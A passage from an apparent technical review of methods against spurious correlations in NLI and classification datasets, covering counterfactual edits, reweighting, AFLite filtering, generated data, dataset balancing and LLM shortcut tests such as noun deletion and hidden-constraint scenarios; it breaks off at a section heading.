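Mixing in ordinary examples prevented most of the loss on SNLI without reducing the gain in consistency. That gain is hard to interpret, though, because the contrast set came from the same process as the training edits. No edit in either set had "neutral" as its new label, so neutral examples made up only a sixth of each. A model could raise its score partly by choosing "neutral" less often. The judges also had to assume that anything a premise doesn't mention is absent from the scene, which can turn a neutral pair into a contradiction. Jaimes reports no results on HANS, MNLI or edits written by people.

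Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *iFlip*, did test on human edits. In their method, a language model rewrites a text and a classifier predicts its label. If the prediction hasn't changed to the target label, the language model rewrites the text again with feedback, which can be the classifier's confidence, a list of the words that most affected its prediction, or the language model's own criticism. The next table gives results in per cent for three ways of training a classifier. The model-written edits come from OLMo2-7B, a small open model. Its feedback was a list of important words chosen by a method called SHAP.

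| Training data | IMDb, originals | IMDb, human edits | SNLI, originals | SNLI, human edits of hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 77.9 | 50.1 | 40.9 | 33.9 |
| Originals and model-written edits | 91.3 | 90.3 | 40.3 | 35.8 |
| Originals and human edits | 92.7 | 91.3 | 58.4 | 57.0 |

On the IMDb film reviews, human and model-written edits did almost equally well. On SNLI, human edits did much better. With model-written edits, no kind of feedback raised accuracy on the human edits above 37%, and guessing gives about 33%. Yilong Wang and colleagues describe the overall advantage of human edits as marginal, which fits only the IMDb results.

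The check may explain part of the difference. An edit passes if the classifier's prediction changes, even if the correct label hasn't. If the classifier relies on negation, an edit that adds an irrelevant "not" would pass, and the next classifier would learn the same shortcut from it. In a film review, changing the prediction usually requires changing the opinions, so the check does less harm. The test also somewhat favours human edits, because people wrote the test edits too. The classifier trained only on originals had half as many examples, so the 40-point gain on edited reviews doesn't come from the pairing alone.

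Other results from 2026 also suggest that the quality of the edits matters. In *Macro* (2026), edits from a language model trained to write better ones improved classifiers on two topic classification datasets, while edits from direct prompting lowered accuracy by 0.8% and 2.2%. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) reports that model-written edits generally made topic classifiers more robust across languages. A few words usually determine the topic label, as with sentiment, so these gains are weak evidence about NLI, where human edits kept a lead of more than 20 points.

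## Reweighting and filtering the training data

Reweighting a dataset takes less work than writing and checking counterfactual edits. It keeps the existing examples and changes how much each one counts in training. Balancing by labelled groups does this for a few known features. Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, tried it for thousands of words at once. On three of four datasets, their weights weakened the links between words and labels, but most models trained on the reweighted data still showed strong signs of the original bias.

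### Weights for thousands of words

Besides SNLI and MNLI, the researchers used QNLI, where a model decides whether a sentence answers a question, and QQP, where it decides whether two questions are duplicates. In these tasks, few people would argue that a single word should reveal the label. Every example gets a weight, and the weights add up to 1. For every word and every label, they should satisfy

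(weight of examples with the word and the label) / (weight of all examples with the word) = 1 / (number of labels)

No set of weights is likely to satisfy thousands of such equations exactly, so the researchers minimised the sum of the squared deviations. In training, they multiplied each example's loss by its weight times the number of examples, so an example of average weight counted as much as it would have without reweighting.

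They included every word that occurred at least 100 times and appeared with every label. The table shows the average gap between a label's share of the examples containing a word and the share expected if the word and label were unrelated. The last two columns give the same measure for 200 random pairs of neighbouring words, which the weights did not target.

| Dataset | Words | Single words, before | Single words, after | Word pairs, before | Word pairs, after |
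|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 3,866 | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.122 |
| MNLI | 6,854 | 0.022 | 0.084 | – | – |
| QNLI | 3,770 | 0.042 | 0.012 | 0.134 | 0.173 |
| QQP | 4,386 | 0.154 | 0.047 | 0.215 | 0.224 |

Reweighting made MNLI worse, probably because its words had little correlation with the labels to begin with. The researchers trained no models on MNLI. The weights removed about 70% of the average deviation on QNLI and QQP, but only about 30% on SNLI.

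Reweighting is difficult when few examples go against a correlation. In SNLI's training data, 2,368 examples with the word "nobody" are contradictions and 13 are not. For the three labels to have equal weight, the 13 exceptions together must count twice as much as the contradictions, so each exception needs about 364 times the weight of an average contradiction. A large network can easily memorise 13 examples. The same problem limited reweighting by group on MNLI.

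### Testing the trained models

To test for remaining bias, Serrano and colleagues took the 50 words with the highest z for each label, leaving out very common words such as "the". They put a test example containing one of these words in the "usual" set if it had the label that the word predicts, and in the "unusual" set if it had a different label. Some examples belong to both sets because they contain words that predict different labels.

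A model that ignores these words should be equally accurate on both sets. A permutation test measures how unlikely the observed difference would be if the errors were spread at random. Suppose a model gets all six usual examples right but only one of four unusual ones. There are 120 ways to distribute seven correct answers over ten examples, and in four of them all six usual examples are correct, so the p-value is 4/120, or about 0.03.

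The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa-large three times on each version of the data. They also trained an LSTM, an older recurrent network, from scratch to rule out pretraining as the source of any bias. For RoBERTa, the table shows the largest p-value from the three runs, which is the weakest evidence of bias.

| Dataset | RoBERTa, original | RoBERTa, reweighted | LSTM, original | LSTM, reweighted |
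|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 2 × 10⁻²³ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 6 × 10⁻⁸³ | 2 × 10⁻⁷⁵ |
| QNLI | 0.05 | 0.76 | 3 × 10⁻⁶¹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| QQP | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶³⁸ | 10⁻⁷⁶² |

After reweighting, all the models still showed significant bias except the RoBERTa models trained on QNLI, which had shown little before. For the LSTM trained on QQP, the evidence of bias became stronger. RoBERTa's validation accuracy changed by only about a point.

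These p-values show that a difference exists but not how large it is. The change from 10⁻²³ to 10⁻¹⁴ doesn't indicate how much bias the weights removed, because with thousands of test examples even a small gap in accuracy gives a tiny p-value. The unusual examples may also be harder for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. SNLI's premises describe photographs, which rarely reveal anyone's preferences, so hypotheses with "favorite" are nearly always neutral. Serrano and colleagues suspect that some of the exceptions are of poor quality, in which case even a model without shortcuts would do worse on them.

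They also point out that extra weight doesn't make the unusual examples more varied. The training data still contains many different contradictions with "nobody" and only a few examples where the word appears with another label.

### How word pairs become unbalanced

Correlations in word pairs could also explain the remaining bias. Balancing single words can even create such a correlation, as in this invented set of four reviews:

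| Review | Label | Original weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funny ending | positive | 1 | 1 |
| Funny ending, dull otherwise | negative | 1 | 2 |
| Funny throughout | positive | 1 | 1 |
| Lovely ending | positive | 1 | 1 |

At first, "funny" and "ending" each appear in three reviews, two of them positive. Doubling the weight of the negative review balances both words. Serrano and colleagues' method leaves out the other words because each occurs with only one label. The pair "funny ending" was balanced before, with one positive and one negative review, but now two thirds of its weight is negative. Any other positive weights that balance both words also give the pair more negative than positive weight.

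Serrano and colleagues suggest that models learn such pairs and, through them, the bias of the individual words. They didn't test whether the models used the pairs. Their random sample also probably contained many rare pairs, whose label shares become more uneven by chance when a few examples get large weights, so part of the increase may be noise.

### Dropping the examples that simple classifiers find easy

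Reweighting requires a list of features, whereas a method called AFLite looks for examples that are suspiciously easy to predict. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, applied it to SNLI as follows:

1. Fine-tune RoBERTa-large on a random tenth of the training data, set that tenth aside, and use the network to turn every remaining pair into a vector.
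2. Train 64 linear classifiers on these vectors, each on a different random sample of 50,000 pairs, and let each predict the labels of the pairs outside its sample.
3. Score each pair by the share of these predictions that are correct.
4. Remove the 10,000 pairs with the highest scores and return to step 2. Stop when fewer than 10,000 pairs score at least 0.75, or when the dataset reaches a chosen size.

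The first test of the algorithm used artificial data, where each point belonged to an inner or an outer ring and three quarters of the points had extra features that revealed which one. After filtering, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 83.5% to 50.7%, but the accuracy of a classifier flexible enough to recognise the rings fell only from 97.0% to 90.7%. The filter had therefore mostly removed the planted shortcut and kept the genuine pattern.

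For SNLI, RoBERTa-large was trained on 182,000 filtered pairs and tested on the non-entailed pairs in HANS. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

| Training data | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 550,000 pairs | 88.4 | 28.2 | 21.7 |
| 182,000 random pairs | 56.6 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
| 182,000 filtered pairs | 94.1 | 46.3 | 38.5 |

Training on the filtered data gave higher scores on non-entailed pairs than training on three times as many unfiltered pairs. However, the filter keeps many more neutral pairs than contradictions, and a model that chooses "neutral" more often will score higher on non-entailed pairs even if it still relies on overlap. The comparison leaves out scores on entailed pairs, which would show how much this matters. On seven other NLI test sets, covering topics such as logic, world knowledge and typing errors, training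 on the filtered data gave scores between 2.7 points lower and 2.1 points higher than training on the full dataset.

The paper's best-known result is a drop in RoBERTa's accuracy on SNLI from 92.6% to 62.6% after a stricter filter cut the training data to 92,000 pairs. The researchers filtered the test data too, so the drop doesn't measure how debiasing affects accuracy on ordinary SNLI pairs. The smaller training set explains little of the drop, since training on 92,000 random pairs gave 88.3% on the ordinary test data. The filter removes examples whose labels are easy to predict from RoBERTa's vectors, so it is bound to lower RoBERTa's score. Filtering also lowered RoBERTa's accuracy from 90.3% to 66.2% on MNLI and from 93.7% to 77.7% on QNLI.

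On SNLI, human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%, which suggests that AFLite removed some pairs that were easy for good reasons. For example, it removed a pair with a premise about a man in a green apron who smiles and the hypothesis "A man smiles". It kept a pair with a premise about a gentleman speaking at a podium and the hypothesis "A man giving a speech", which is labeled neutral, though many readers would call it an entailment. Like a briefly trained bias-only model, AFLite can't distinguish examples that are easy because of a spurious correlation from examples that are easy for other reasons.

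### Generating new examples and filtering by z

Filtering leaves less data to train on. In *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022) compensated for this with machine-generated pairs. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to generate a premise, a label and a hypothesis, in that order, and penalised it for giving the same hypothesis a high probability under a wrong label. They then used an NLI model trained on the original data to discard pairs whose label it assigned a low probability.

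Next, they built a new dataset in batches. Before each batch, they computed z for every feature and label in the data accepted so far and marked the features with the highest z for each label. They rejected any new example that contained a feature marked for that example's label. For example, if "nobody" is already too common among contradictions, the filter rejects further contradictions with "nobody" but still accepts entailments with it. The features included single words, pairs of neighbouring words, hypothesis length, word overlap and the predictions of a hypothesis-only BERT.

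The generator had learned SNLI's artefacts so well that the filter would have rejected about 85% of its output, so the researchers trained it further to avoid the marked features. They combined the accepted pairs with either the original dataset or a filtered version of it. The table gives BERT's accuracy in per cent on both datasets, on their Hard examples and on HANS after training on MNLI.

| Training data | SNLI | SNLI Hard | MNLI | MNLI Hard | HANS |
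|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.5 | 80.3 | 83.9 | 76.4 | 54.4 ± 2.6 |
| Original and generated | 90.7 | 81.8 | 84.7 | 79.0 | 62.6 ± 5.9 |
| Filtered original and generated | 88.1 | 82.8 | 82.6 | 78.9 | 67.7 ± 3.5 |

Adding generated pairs to the complete original data improved every score. Filtering the original data as well gave the best result on HANS but lowered the SNLI score by 2.4 points and the MNLI score by 1.3. The HANS gains look large partly because the baseline of 54.4% is unusually low for BERT.

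The new datasets are also nearly twice as large as the originals, so some of the improvement may come from the extra data. Larger models gained less. RoBERTa-large improved by 2.9 points on HANS and 0.3 on MNLI Hard. Generated data can also improve results when combined with a bias-only model. In single runs, adding the generated pairs to the original MNLI data raised the HANS score of product of experts from 63.4% to 68.8%.

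The 59.6% on HANS that Wu and colleagues list for AFLite is not directly comparable with their own higher results. It is the average of the three non-entailed scores in the AFLite table above, whereas their results also cover entailed pairs.

### Pruning answers to truthfulness questions

*Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara et al., 2026) filters data by a short list of features instead of general predictability. It examines TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions in which a model chooses between a correct and an incorrect answer. A classifier that never saw the questions identified the correct answers with 68.9% accuracy using only six features, such as the number of negations, the share of hedging words and the length.

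Their algorithm repeatedly removes the pair of answers that most strengthens these cues and refits the classifier. Once the classifier does little better than chance, the algorithm restores any pairs that don't bring the leakage back. This left 476 of the 790 pairs. Leakage, measured as how often the classifier ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one (0.5 is chance), fell from 0.715 to 0.528. When AFLite removed the same number of pairs, leakage fell only to 0.603.

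The researchers then used the answers to train classifiers on the vectors of nine pretrained models and tested them on two new sets of 131 pairs. In one set, the false answers had the surface cues of true ones. Average accuracy on this set was 48.6% after training on all of TruthfulQA and 58.5% after training on the pruned version. On naturally written answers, pruning lowered accuracy from 62.9% to 60.6%, but a random subset of the same size gave 61.4%, so most of the loss came from having fewer examples. The first test favours the method because its false answers imitate the six features used for pruning. Namjoo and colleagues also acknowledge that negation may be partly a genuine sign of truth here, since the right answer to a question about a misconception is often a denial.

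Other recent results on filtering are mixed. *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) reports that a filter based on training examples' influence scored 69.2% on robustness in causal reasoning but 23.6% in a financial task, where it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning. Fazla and Hashemi (2026) studied photographs in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* and found that the usual measures of an example's difficulty mostly reflect the spurious feature. They scored the difficulty of genuine and spurious features separately. Training on a tenth of the bird photographs, selected this way, raised worst-group accuracy from 81.2% to 91.9%.

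### Why removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy

Even a correctly identified spurious feature can be costly to remove. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, explain this with a linear model that has more features than training examples. Let a and b be genuine features, y the value to predict, and s a spurious feature that adds no information beyond a and b:

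y = 2a + 2b

s = a + cb

The only training example has a = 1 and b = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2. Many sets of weights fit this example perfectly. Khani and Liang assume that training finds the set with the smallest sum of squares, as gradient descent does in simple linear models.

Without s, the model gives a a weight of 2 and b a weight of 0, because it has never seen b vary. With s, it can split the weight equally between a and s, which lowers the sum of squares from 4 to 2. Its prediction is then

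a + s = 2a + cb

The spurious feature s supplies a weight of c for b, whose true weight is 2. If c is 3, the model's error is b with s and 2b without it. Removing s therefore increases the error when c is between 0 and 4, and reduces it when c is outside that range.

A third genuine feature, d, shows why groups can fare differently. Let y = 2a + 2b + 2d and s = a + 2b − 2d, with b and d both zero in training. The model with s predicts 2a + 2b − 2d, which is right about b and badly wrong about d. Removing s hurts a group whose members differ mainly in b and helps one whose members differ mainly in d. (One sentence in the paper has these two groups the wrong way round.)

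Khani and Liang proved that removing a spurious feature can either raise or lower a model's error, even when the data are balanced so that the feature is independent of the label in both training and test data. The effect depends on genuine features that the training data don't cover. Removing one spurious feature can also make a model rely more on another.

They tested this on toxic comment detection by replacing 17 identity terms with a placeholder and training on 500 labelled comments. Accuracy fell from 90.1% to 89.0%, but the model no longer changed its answer when one identity term was swapped for another. The worst such swaps reduced the original model's accuracy to 74.9%. The largest gap in accuracy between identities shrank from 70.1 to 28.4 percentage points for toxic comments and from 20.5 to 1.8 for harmless ones.

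These averages hide large changes on comments containing "gay", where accuracy rose by 19 points for harmless comments and fell by 40 for toxic ones. The linear example can't fully explain this, because identity terms are sometimes relevant. Khani and Liang note that some comments are toxic when made about one group but not another, and that some of the labels are biased. The small training set probably matters too, since in an experiment with images of digits, removing the spurious feature reduced accuracy less as training data increased.

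One remedy is to use a model with the spurious feature to label additional texts, then train a second model without that feature on the original and new labels. In the linear case, the second model makes the same predictions as the first without using the spurious feature directly. On toxic comments, this method recovered about half of the accuracy lost by removing the feature, reaching 89.6%.

### Balancing until nothing is left

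Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that balancing single words, then pairs, then longer combinations would eventually leave a model with nothing to learn. In their example, "very good" and "not bad" are labelled positive and "very bad" and "not good" negative, so each word occurs once with each label. A model can fit these texts by learning how "not" changes meaning, or by memorising the four pairs, in which case it will misjudge "not very good". Balancing the pairs as well would mean adding "very good" with a negative label and "not good" with a positive one. That would prevent memorisation, but it would also remove all evidence of what "not" means.

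The same holds for any dataset. If every combination of words is balanced, up to the length of the longest text, each complete text is equally likely to have any label. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate level of balancing would remove every spurious correlation and still leave enough to learn from. They accept that partial balancing can improve generalisation, as it did for Wu and colleagues, so their argument is against aiming for complete balance, not against filtering in general.

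Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that complete balancing would be undesirable even if it were possible. People rely on default assumptions when a text leaves something out, for instance that an elephant is taller than a zebra or that someone who receives a gift is happy. These assumptions are sometimes wrong, but a reader without them would understand very little. Schwartz and Stanovsky make an exception for social stereotypes, which they think models should not use.

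Filtered benchmarks haven't stayed difficult for long. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense built with an earlier form of adversarial filtering, the best accuracy rose from 47% to 93% within about two years. Schwartz and Stanovsky suspect that larger models find subtler shortcuts, although some of the rise may reflect real improvement.

Their first alternative is to collect more examples of negation, sarcasm and metaphor, so that models learn how context changes a word's meaning. The second is to let models abstain or ask for more information. They gave a RoBERTa sentiment classifier the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", which leaves unclear whether the surprise was pleasant. The model labelled it positive with 99.99% confidence, and "great" or "surprise" was among the most influential words. Abstaining is somewhat at odds with their defence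 of default assumptions, since a model would need a way to detect when a default is good enough. The third alternative is to give a pretrained model only a few labelled examples, or none, so that it isn't exposed to most of the annotation artefacts in a large training set. It may still have learned other spurious correlations during pretraining.

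## Large language models used without training on the task

Most of the methods so far change what a model learns from labelled examples. A large language model (LLM) can do the same tasks with few or no labelled examples, which is one of the approaches Schwartz and Stanovsky suggested. LLMs have also had far more pretraining than BERT, but experiments with BERT and RoBERTa had already suggested a limit to how far better pretraining can reduce the problem.

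### What pretraining added to BERT

Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, asked why pretrained models do better on HANS. They fine-tuned several networks on MNLI, with five runs each. BERT-base scored 49.9% on HANS when it started from random weights and 62.5% when it started from its pretrained ones. More pretraining data and larger networks helped further, as in the scores cited earlier from He's slides. (The slides give BERT-large 74.1%, which in the paper is RoBERTa-base's score. BERT-large scored 71.4%.)

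Tu and colleagues suspected that the models had learned from the few exceptions to the overlap heuristic in MNLI, rather than rejecting the heuristic because of what pretraining had taught them about language. They counted 727 non-entailed training pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. In the removal experiment mentioned earlier, they tested this idea by ranking all non-entailed pairs by word overlap and removing more and more of them, starting with those with the most overlap. Once they had removed 6.4% (apparently of the whole training set, or about 25,000 pairs), most pretrained models did no better on HANS than guessing. RoBERTa-large held up slightly better than the others, but it also got worse.

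Exceptions to a spurious correlation help only if there are enough of them for that pattern. QQP, the set of question pairs, contains 247 pairs that use the same words but aren't duplicates. BERT-base scored 36.1% on PAWS, the test set built from such pairs, below the 40.6% of the network without pretraining. PAWS sentences are longer and more complex than those in HANS. Models trained directly on PAWS needed nearly 12,000 examples to reach about 90%, while models trained on HANS quickly reached 100%.

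Training BERT on other datasets at the same time, including MNLI and SNLI, raised the PAWS score to 45.9%. Most of this gain depended on the exceptions in QQP. The gain shrank to about two points when Tu and colleagues removed 228 of these exceptions, while removing 228 random pairs led to a drop of only 1.6 points. In these experiments, pretraining and extra data made a model better at learning from exceptions, but the model still needed them.

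### Shortcuts in the prompt

Users often give an LLM a few labelled examples in the prompt, and these can themselves contain a spurious correlation. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) added the sentence "This is a shortcut." to the prompt examples with one particular label, then to test texts with the opposite label. On SST-2 film reviews, this reduced the accuracy of OPT-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters, by 33.7 points from 96.0%. Adding the sentence to only one of eight examples still caused a large drop. Tang and colleagues concluded that larger models rely more on such shortcuts, but on product reviews OPT-13B lost less accuracy than the three smaller OPT models did.

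Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested LLMs on pairs from HANS and on altered MNLI pairs. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-4 got 85.6% of ordinary MNLI pairs right, but only 54.3% when each hypothesis ended in an irrelevant true statement such as "and green is not red". Adding examples to the prompt could lower accuracy on some pairs. With three MNLI examples, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the non-entailed constituent pairs in HANS fell from 40.2% to 9.3%, while its accuracy on the entailed ones rose from 67.5% to 96.7%.

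It can be hard to tell from raw accuracy why a model makes such errors. With examples in the prompt, the small model ChatGLM3-6B got every entailed HANS pair right and every non-entailed one wrong. It could have relied entirely on overlap, or it may have answered "entailment" to nearly everything, since it scored only 35.6% on ordinary MNLI pairs, where giving the same answer every time would score about 33%. LLaMA2-70B showed almost the same pattern on HANS but scored 57.8% on MNLI, so reliance on overlap is a more plausible explanation for its errors. Newer work corrects for models' preferences for particular answers. It also uses test items written after the models were trained, because their training data may have included the older datasets from the web.

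### Deleting the nouns

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, deleted all nouns from both sentences of each NLI pair and measured how well models could still label the pairs. The MNLI premise "Met my first girlfriend that way" becomes "Met my first that", and the hypothesis "I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later" becomes "I didn't meet my first until later". People find many such pairs difficult or impossible to label, though in this one "didn't" still hints at a contradiction.

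Models differ in their accuracy on complete text, so the researchers compared the share of above-chance accuracy that each one keeps:

R = 100 × (accuracy without nouns − chance) / (accuracy on complete text − chance)

R is the percentage of a model's above-chance accuracy that remains when nouns are removed. A model that loses no accuracy has an R of 100, and one that falls to chance, which is 33.3% with three labels, has an R of 0. RoBERTa-base, fine-tuned on MNLI, scored 87.8% on complete pairs and 72.8% without nouns, so its R is 100 × (72.8 − 33.3) / (87.8 − 33.3), or about 72.

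Deleting words also pushes LLMs towards a single answer. Without nouns, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of the MNLI pairs. To correct for this, the researchers subtracted each label's average score over the whole dataset from the model's score for that label, then chose the label with the highest result. For example, if the average scores are −0.3 for neutral and −2.5 for each of the other labels, and a pair scores −0.4 for neutral, −1.6 for contradiction and −3.0 for entailment, the uncorrected answer is neutral. After subtraction the scores are −0.1, 0.9 and −0.5, so the corrected answer is contradiction. The correction raised DeepSeek's R on MNLI from 22 to 49, so its preference for one label had hidden more than half of the apparent retention.

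For comparison, they used ANLI, a 2020 dataset whose annotators had to write hypotheses that fooled strong models, which leaves less room for simple cues. The table shows percentage accuracy on complete text, and R after deleting the nouns. ANLI results are averages over its three parts.

| Model | MNLI, complete | MNLI, R | ANLI, complete | ANLI, R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8 | 72 | 56.1 | 24 |
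| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 63 | 75.2 | 29 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 70 | 61.6 | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 68 | 51.4 | 14 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2 | 47 | 55.6 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 56 | 71.4 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 49 | 57.7 | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 36 | 63.6 | 23 |
| Grok 4.7 (reasons first) | 71.8 | 43 | 77.9 | 38 |

Every system that answers directly kept 36 to 72% on MNLI and 14 to 29% on ANLI. Model size made little difference. The two OLMo models, which had the same pretraining data, kept 70% and 68% on MNLI, even though the larger one was ten points more accurate on complete ANLI pairs.

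Cues may not fully explain the difference between the datasets. Deleting the numerals left the four open-weight LLMs with 96 to 98% of their above-chance accuracy on MNLI but only 65 to 71% on ANLI. ANLI pairs evidently depend more on specific details, so deleting the nouns may also remove more genuine evidence there. Cues in the hypothesis also don't explain all the accuracy that remains on MNLI after the nouns are deleted. The same four models kept 47 to 70% of their above-chance accuracy without the nouns, but only 17 to 39% without the premise. Much of the rest must come from comparing what is left of the two sentences, and some of that comparison may be legitimate.

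### Memorised pairs or surface cues

Models may also score well on damaged MNLI pairs because they memorised the originals. MNLI has been on the web since 2017, and a model trained on a pair might reproduce its label even with words missing. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis first searched OLMo's published pretraining data for text from MNLI and ANLI. They found text from 21% of the MNLI premises and from more than 70% of the premises in the first two parts of ANLI, which come from Wikipedia. Long hypotheses from either dataset rarely appeared. Damaging the pairs reduced accuracy about as much when their premises were in the data as when they were not. However, the search could detect only exact copies, and it covered the data for OLMo 2, which may differ from OLMo 3's.

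The researchers made a cleaner comparison with new test items, using premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two LLMs that were not being tested wrote hypotheses in two styles. The first style followed the MNLI instructions and examples, and the second ruled out well-known cues such as negation in contradictions. Volunteers labelled the pairs, and the researchers kept those where every label matched the intended one. This left 168 MNLI-style pairs and 148 cue-free pairs, plus 52 pairs of old and revised sentences from Wikipedia. A classifier trained on MNLI hypotheses alone labelled 65.5% of the MNLI-style pairs correctly, but only 41.9% of the cue-free ones.

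If memorisation explained the results on MNLI, the models should do badly on both kinds of new pair when the nouns are removed. If cues explained them, the models should do better on the MNLI-style pairs, and this advantage should disappear when the cue words are removed. To remove the cue words, the researchers kept only nouns and verbs, which turned the hypothesis about the girlfriend into "did meet girlfriend". The table shows R for both kinds of deletion.

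| Model | No nouns, MNLI style | No nouns, cue-free | Only nouns and verbs, MNLI style | Only nouns and verbs, cue-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 73 | 54 | 59 | 74 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 54 | 45 | 50 | 68 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 52 | 37 | 42 | 68 |
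| Grok 4.7 | 50 | 42 | – | – |

All eight models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style pairs when the nouns were missing. The order reversed in all seven models that the researchers tested on nouns and verbs alone. Memorisation can't explain this, because no model had seen the pairs. Some models may also have memorised parts of MNLI itself.

The reversal rules out the explanation that the MNLI-style pairs are just easier under any damage. But the cue-free hypotheses are also longer, so they may retain more useful content when only nouns and verbs are left. Some differences, such as DeepSeek's 53 against 49, are small for sets of this size, and most pairs had only one annotator. The agreement among the models is stronger evidence than any single row, although they were all tested on the same pairs, so any peculiarities of that sample could affect all of their results.

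A simpler check is to give an LLM the hypothesis alone. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian culture, reports F1 scores of 21 to 29% for two LLMs tested this way, compared with 77 to 88% on complete pairs. The paper takes the low scores as a sign that the dataset has few artefacts. This is a weaker test than training a hypothesis-only classifier, because an LLM that hasn't trained on the dataset has had no chance to learn its peculiarities. The LLM may also sensibly answer "neutral" when there is no premise.

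### Cues in complete text

A model that uses a cue when the nouns are missing may not rely on it when the text is complete. Guessing "contradiction" is reasonable when the only text available is "I didn't meet my first until later". On complete cue-free pairs, the eight models scored between 93% and 98%, one to five points below their scores on complete MNLI-style pairs, so they can draw these inferences without the cues. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore treat the deletion test more as a measure of what a benchmark can distinguish than of whether a model understands language.

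High accuracy doesn't prove the absence of a shortcut either, since the shortcut might fail only when a strong cue points to the wrong answer. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Model Says Walk* with complete everyday questions. In one, someone wants to wash their car, the car wash is 100 metres away, and the model has to recommend walking or driving. The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to be there. Like negation, distance is relevant to the answer but not sufficient for it, so it isn't spurious in the way a director's name is.

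Li and colleagues measured how strongly seven open-weight models preferred "walk" to "drive" for a trip to a car wash, at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where no car is needed. A model that accounted for the need to bring the car would prefer driving to the car wash at any distance. Instead, the preference for walking fell with distance in nearly the same way for both trips, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.97 between the curves. The need for the car lowered the car-wash curve by a roughly constant amount, but distance still affected the decision. At 100 metres, six of the seven models recommended walking to the car wash. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, recommended driving, but only because it had little preference for walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away.

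So a right answer can come from a default. To detect this, the researchers wrote 100 pairs of scenarios that differ in one small fact. In one, changing "couch" to "lamp" removes the need for a vehicle. Their measure is

selectivity = P(constrained choice, constraint present) − P(constrained choice, constraint absent)

A model that always recommends driving gets every car-wash question right but has a selectivity of zero. The table gives some of the results for the 100 pairs.

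| Model | Constrained choice, constraint present | Constrained choice, constraint absent | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint, but in 18% of trials it acted on one that wasn't there. The human figures somewhat overstate performance because the same ratings were used to select the scenarios. Selectivity also doesn't show which words caused an error. Accuracy on a separate set of questions rose from 70.0% to 76.1% and then 84.3% as the researchers weakened the misleading cue, which is more direct evidence that cues matter. Unlike the noun-deletion test, these questions show errors on complete text, but they don't establish how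 often the same models rely on negation or word overlap in NLI.

### Reasoning before answering

In the noun-deletion test, Grok 4.7 was the only model that reasons before answering, and the only one that kept nearly as much on ANLI (38%) as on MNLI (43%). It is too early to credit the reasoning for this. The researchers tested Grok on 400 pairs per task, so the MNLI figure has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. They also couldn't correct for a preference for one label, because Grok's provider doesn't release answer scores. On the new pairs, Grok kept more in the MNLI style than in the cue-free style, as the other models did.

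Yuan and colleagues found that asking ordinary LLMs to reason step by step gave large but uneven gains. GPT-4's accuracy on the non-entailed constituent pairs rose from 80% to 94%, while its accuracy on the entailed pairs hardly changed. LLaMA3-70B's accuracy rose from 11.1% to 71.6% on the non-entailed pairs but fell from 83.9% to 48.5% on the entailed pairs. Its average accuracy across the two types rose by only about 13 points, so much of the apparent gain came from answering "entailment" less often.

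One prompt meant to help with hidden constraints raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by nine points on questions where a constraint usually applied, but it didn't improve the model's selectivity on the paired scenarios. Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and model that Li and colleagues had planned to test in this way raised selectivity. The preference for walking to the car wash also didn't consistently rise or fall with model size.

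### Word overlap inside the model

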